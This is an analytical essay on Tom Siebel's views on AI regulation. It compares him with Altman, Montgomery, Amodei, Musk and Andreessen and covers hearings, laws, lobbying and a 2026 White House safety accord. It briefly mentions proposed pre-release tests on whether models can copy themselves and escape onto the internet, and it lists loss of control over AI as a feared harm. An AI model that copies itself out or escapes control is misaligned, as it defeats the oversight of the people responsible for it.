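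Some material can be removed within 24 hours. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the victim reports it. Erasing all of a person's data is harder because copies sit in backups and other people's messages. No one has a reliable way to remove one person's posts from a trained AI model without retraining it. Siebel probably meant "all the records" to cover only databases. If the phrase also covered trained models, a single request could make it illegal to keep running one.

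Someone would also have to check whether the data have gone. Users can't look inside a company's servers, but an inspector can check them because a database is explicable, so Siebel's main argument against inspectors doesn't apply here. He may well agree, since in an undated CNBC interview, summarised in C3 AI's *Social Implications of AI*, he said of social media that regulators would have to "step up their game and do their job".

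The nearest American precedent for the jail threat is in food and drug law, which can hold executives criminally responsible for violations they had the power to prevent, even without proof that they knew about them. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, and in 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers to three months each after a salmonella outbreak. FDA inspectors supplied the evidence in the supermarket case, and Siebel considers the FDA an impossible model for AI.

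### What the law already covers

Legislators have already dealt with much of his list, at least in part:

| Harm | Existing law | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | EU AI Act ban, since February 2025 | National regulators |
| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | EU AI Act ban, since February 2025 | National regulators |
| Health predictions that raise premiums | US Affordable Care Act and Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, for health insurance | State and federal insurance regulators |
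| Software that refuses care | California's SB 1120, since January 2025, which leaves decisions on medical need to clinicians | State health and insurance regulators |
| Biased hiring and promotion | Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | A federal commission and private lawsuits |
| Addictive feeds for children | California's SB 976 of 2024, most of which survived an early court challenge in 2025 | State Attorney General |

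Siebel's prediction about insurance rates is wrong for most Americans who buy their own health insurance. Since 2014, insurers have been allowed to vary those premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use, so a forecast of diabetes doesn't affect the price. His prediction is more plausible for life and disability insurance, where the federal limits don't apply.

Europe treats hiring software and health insurance pricing as "high-risk" uses, which are legal if the supplier meets requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the EU's delay of these requirements, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Neither these requirements nor the EU's bans would have stopped the requests Siebel says he refused. The Act exempts systems used only for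 military, defence or national security purposes, which would probably include systems for army promotions and for a security service's search for extremists.

Agencies enforce most of the laws in the table, but many of those agencies are decades old, and Siebel objects only to new ones. Lawsuits also help enforce the laws. In October 2023 more than 40 state attorneys general sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young users, relying largely on consumer-protection law. This is close to the enforcement he has in mind. Its weakness is that prosecutors choose which cases to bring. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results, the kind that apply when an algorithm is unintentionally biased.

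Siebel's advice to "pass some laws" can be hard to carry out, as it was for elections. In the week he gave Fortune that advice, Newsom signed AB 2839, which banned distributing deceptive AI-made election material in the months around a vote. A federal judge blocked most of the law within three weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating free speech.

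## How he differs from other AI executives

On 16 May 2023, two weeks after Siebel's session at EmTech, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how to regulate AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them, but Siebel thought the pleading was fake.

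### A licence for models, or rules for uses

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for instance on whether they can copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. He told another senator that he wanted licences for more powerful models, on the way to artificial general intelligence, and not for what the models of 2023 could do.

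Montgomery asked for what IBM calls "precision regulation", which governs particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules. A bank that uses software to decide on loans, for example, might have to test it for bias and attest that it had done so. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI needed its own agency, she said "I don't think so", and Graham told her he couldn't understand how she could say that. She conceded that some AI tools might "potentially" need licences.

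Siebel's position is close to Montgomery's, since both want rules on how AI is used and neither wants a new agency. But Montgomery would require companies to assess their riskier products in advance, whereas Siebel would mostly leave them alone until somebody breaks the law. She said the EU AI Act's approach made "a ton of sense", while he found the Act close to incomprehensible. She also urged companies to appoint a lead official for AI ethics, but he had called ethics officers a cop-out.

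Senator Mazie Hirono told Montgomery that she didn't see how a law could sort AI by use, because the same tool can write a joke or produce something for an election fraud. Her objection also applies to Siebel. It seems less serious than she thought, because a law against election fraud can punish the fraud without classifying the tool. But it becomes serious when the harm is so large that punishing it afterwards isn't enough, and Altman wanted to license models that might do harm on that scale.

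Siebel and Altman disagree sharply about the agency, although Siebel's jibe about an FDA for algorithms doesn't quite fit Altman's proposal. Marcus was the one who proposed a review like the FDA's at this hearing. Altman's precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and his threshold would have excluded nearly all of Siebel's "millions of algorithms".

### Were they lying?

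Axios reported that at the summit in November 2023, Siebel said Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai were "playing rope-a-dope" with Congress and the regulators. The phrase comes from Muhammad Ali, who leaned on the ropes in a 1974 title fight and let George Foreman tire himself out punching. Siebel presumably meant that the two men were inviting regulation to wear the regulators out. In April 2024, he told Runtime that executives who ask Congress to regulate them are "lying through their teeth".

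Altman was lying only if he didn't want regulation when he asked for it. Showing that his proposed agency would have failed, or that he later dropped the idea, doesn't prove that. Siebel's argument is only about whether the agency would work. He says the executives know that nobody understands the models, and concludes that they can't be serious about inspecting them. But Altman had proposed testing the models, which doesn't require anyone to explain them. He could have sincerely believed in his agency even if Siebel is right that it couldn't have worked.

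Altman did drop the idea. When he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and he answered that it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The question was loaded, and a person could dislike the process Cruz described but still want a licence for the few most powerful models. Altman didn't mention such a licence in his answer, however. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

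Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also warned the same hearing against requiring approval before release, although Microsoft had proposed licences for highly capable models in May 2023. The mood in Washington had changed too, since the new president wanted to remove barriers to AI. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose "main guess" was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

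If Altman changed his mind, that suggests, if anything, that he meant what he first said. OpenAI's private actions around 2023 are a better test of his sincerity. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to show that the company had tried to weaken the EU AI Act, mostly in 2022. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also wanted to be able to update its systems for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out wording that OpenAI had opposed. In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though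 he later took that back.

This looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Altman was lying to the Senate. GPT-3 was a weak model even by the standards of 2023, and he was asking for licences only for much stronger ones. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at the request of European policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in August 2024 is harder to excuse. The bill did not require developers to get approval, so it was milder than Altman's own proposal, and it covered only the kind of powerful model he had said worried him. OpenAI argued that the rules should be federal. That is a respectable argument, since Altman had asked Congress and not California to act, but Congress had done nothing in the 15 months since.

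Altman has since moved partway back to his earlier position. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he praised the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026. The administration's voluntary framework can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman said this kind of work with government safety institutes would matter more as models improved, and that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. So he now supports review before release, at least when the company is free to refuse it. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it is.

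Altman changed his position, but nobody has shown that he was lying in 2023. The accusation fits Pichai even less well. In June 2023 his company, Google, told the US Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators to a "Department of AI", the sort of agency that Siebel accused him of pretending to want.

### Musk, Amodei and Andreessen

Siebel also accused Elon Musk of hypocrisy. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Siebel told the Axios audience that Musk had meanwhile been "furiously working away" on his own chatbot, Grok, and added, "Well played, Elon." Grok came out about eight months after the letter.

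Siebel's dates are about right. Musk had registered xAI, the company behind Grok, roughly two weeks before the letter appeared. But the letter didn't ask anyone to stop building models weaker than GPT-4, and the first Grok was weaker in xAI's own tests. Musk therefore didn't violate the letter's wording, though a pause on the most advanced models would obviously have helped a company that was starting late.

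Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence that he is sincere. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should "probably" pass the bill, and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, as Confino reported. This time he was backing a rule that would probably have covered the next large models from his own company, xAI. He has been more selective about regulation since then. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and that December it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

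*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. In July 2023 he told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by government experts. He too has since called for weaker requirements. In a June 2025 New York Times article, he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and proposed a federal rule requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for serious risks and reduce them.

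Anthropic once shared Siebel's main complaint about SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop the state agency the bill then proposed and focus on punishing developers after harm had occurred. After legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, its CEO, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Siebel still attacked the bill a month later.

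Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, which applies to it, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The size of the donation suggests that the company does want regulation. Its reasons may be selfish, since rules can be harder on smaller competitors, a criticism that both OpenAI and Anthropic have faced.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made that criticism in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared some of the executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, and said they wanted the government to protect them from competition. Siebel's accusation sounds similar but conflicts with Andreessen's, because Siebel thinks the executives don't want regulation at all. Altman's 2025 testimony fits Siebel's version better, because a company that expected licences to protect it would have little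 reason to call prior approval disastrous.

Andreessen is closer to Siebel on policy than Altman or Amodei is. He argues in his essay that the law already forbids most of the crimes people might commit with AI, so the authorities can simply enforce it. Siebel wants new laws, especially on privacy and social media. (Andreessen has long sat on Meta's board.) In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's law on frontier models.

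The table simplifies all six positions:

| Executive | Review before release | Rules on uses | Main harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siebel | No | Yes, through new laws and the courts | People misusing data, predictions and social media |
| Montgomery (2023) | For some tools, "potentially" | Yes, strictest for the riskiest uses | Bias, and AI that people don't know they are dealing with |
| Altman | Compulsory licence in 2023, voluntary review in 2026 | Some, such as labels on AI images | Serious harm from much stronger models |
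| Amodei | Compulsory tests in 2023, published safety plans in 2025 | Not his main concern | Biological weapons and loss of control over AI |
| Musk | Backed SB 1047, which required no approval | Not his main concern | AI that escapes human control |
| Andreessen | No | Mostly laws that already exist | China winning the AI race |

### Siebel's own interest

Siebel's own record could be called "rope-a-dope," the charge he makes against other AI executives. He has asked for regulation in general terms since 2020, but when legislators wrote specific rules, in the EU AI Act and SB 1047, he attacked them. The measure he praised most warmly, Newsom's executive order, imposed no rules on AI companies.

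The rules Siebel favours most would do C3 AI little harm. It doesn't run a social network, so his threat to jail social media executives wouldn't affect it. Licences for frontier developers would hurt it only if they reduced its choice of suppliers or raised the prices it pays. C3 AI benefits from competition among model developers, and Siebel told the Axios summit that he saw no reason to believe OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook or Google would win the AI contest.

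Reviewing every algorithm would be a far greater burden for Siebel's company, C3 AI, than for OpenAI. C3 AI was worth roughly $1.7 billion in December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., while OpenAI was reportedly raising money that September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If review cost each company $20 million a year, the expense would be negligible for OpenAI but would equal about 8% of C3 AI's annual revenue. Siebel therefore had a good commercial reason to ridicule the idea of an FDA for algorithms.

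There is also evidence that he means what he says. In about 2019, well before C3 AI began using outside language models, he was already calling it crazy to have agencies regulate algorithms. He tells unflattering stories about officials even though governments are among his best customers. His proposed ban on dangerous models, read literally, would outlaw some that his own products depend on, and a careful lobbyist would not ask for that. His business probably affects which dangers he notices more than how honestly he talks about them.

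### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). C3 AI is not a party. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". It seems to be binding only in that sense, since *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a report that calls it nonbinding. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

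On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had bought earlier in the year.

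It is unclear whether Siebel has commented on the accord. News coverage of him in 2026 was mostly about C3 AI's products and share price, but a remark at a conference could easily have gone unreported.

Siebel would probably like parts of the accord. It sets up no new regulator, and it gives company boards some of the responsibility he wanted them to take in 2020. But he asked for laws, and the accord is voluntary, so a prosecutor can't charge a company with breaking it. The auditors will also have to examine the same unexplained models as Siebel's "government bureaucrat", and if that makes the job impossible for an official, it is also impossible for an auditor the company pays.
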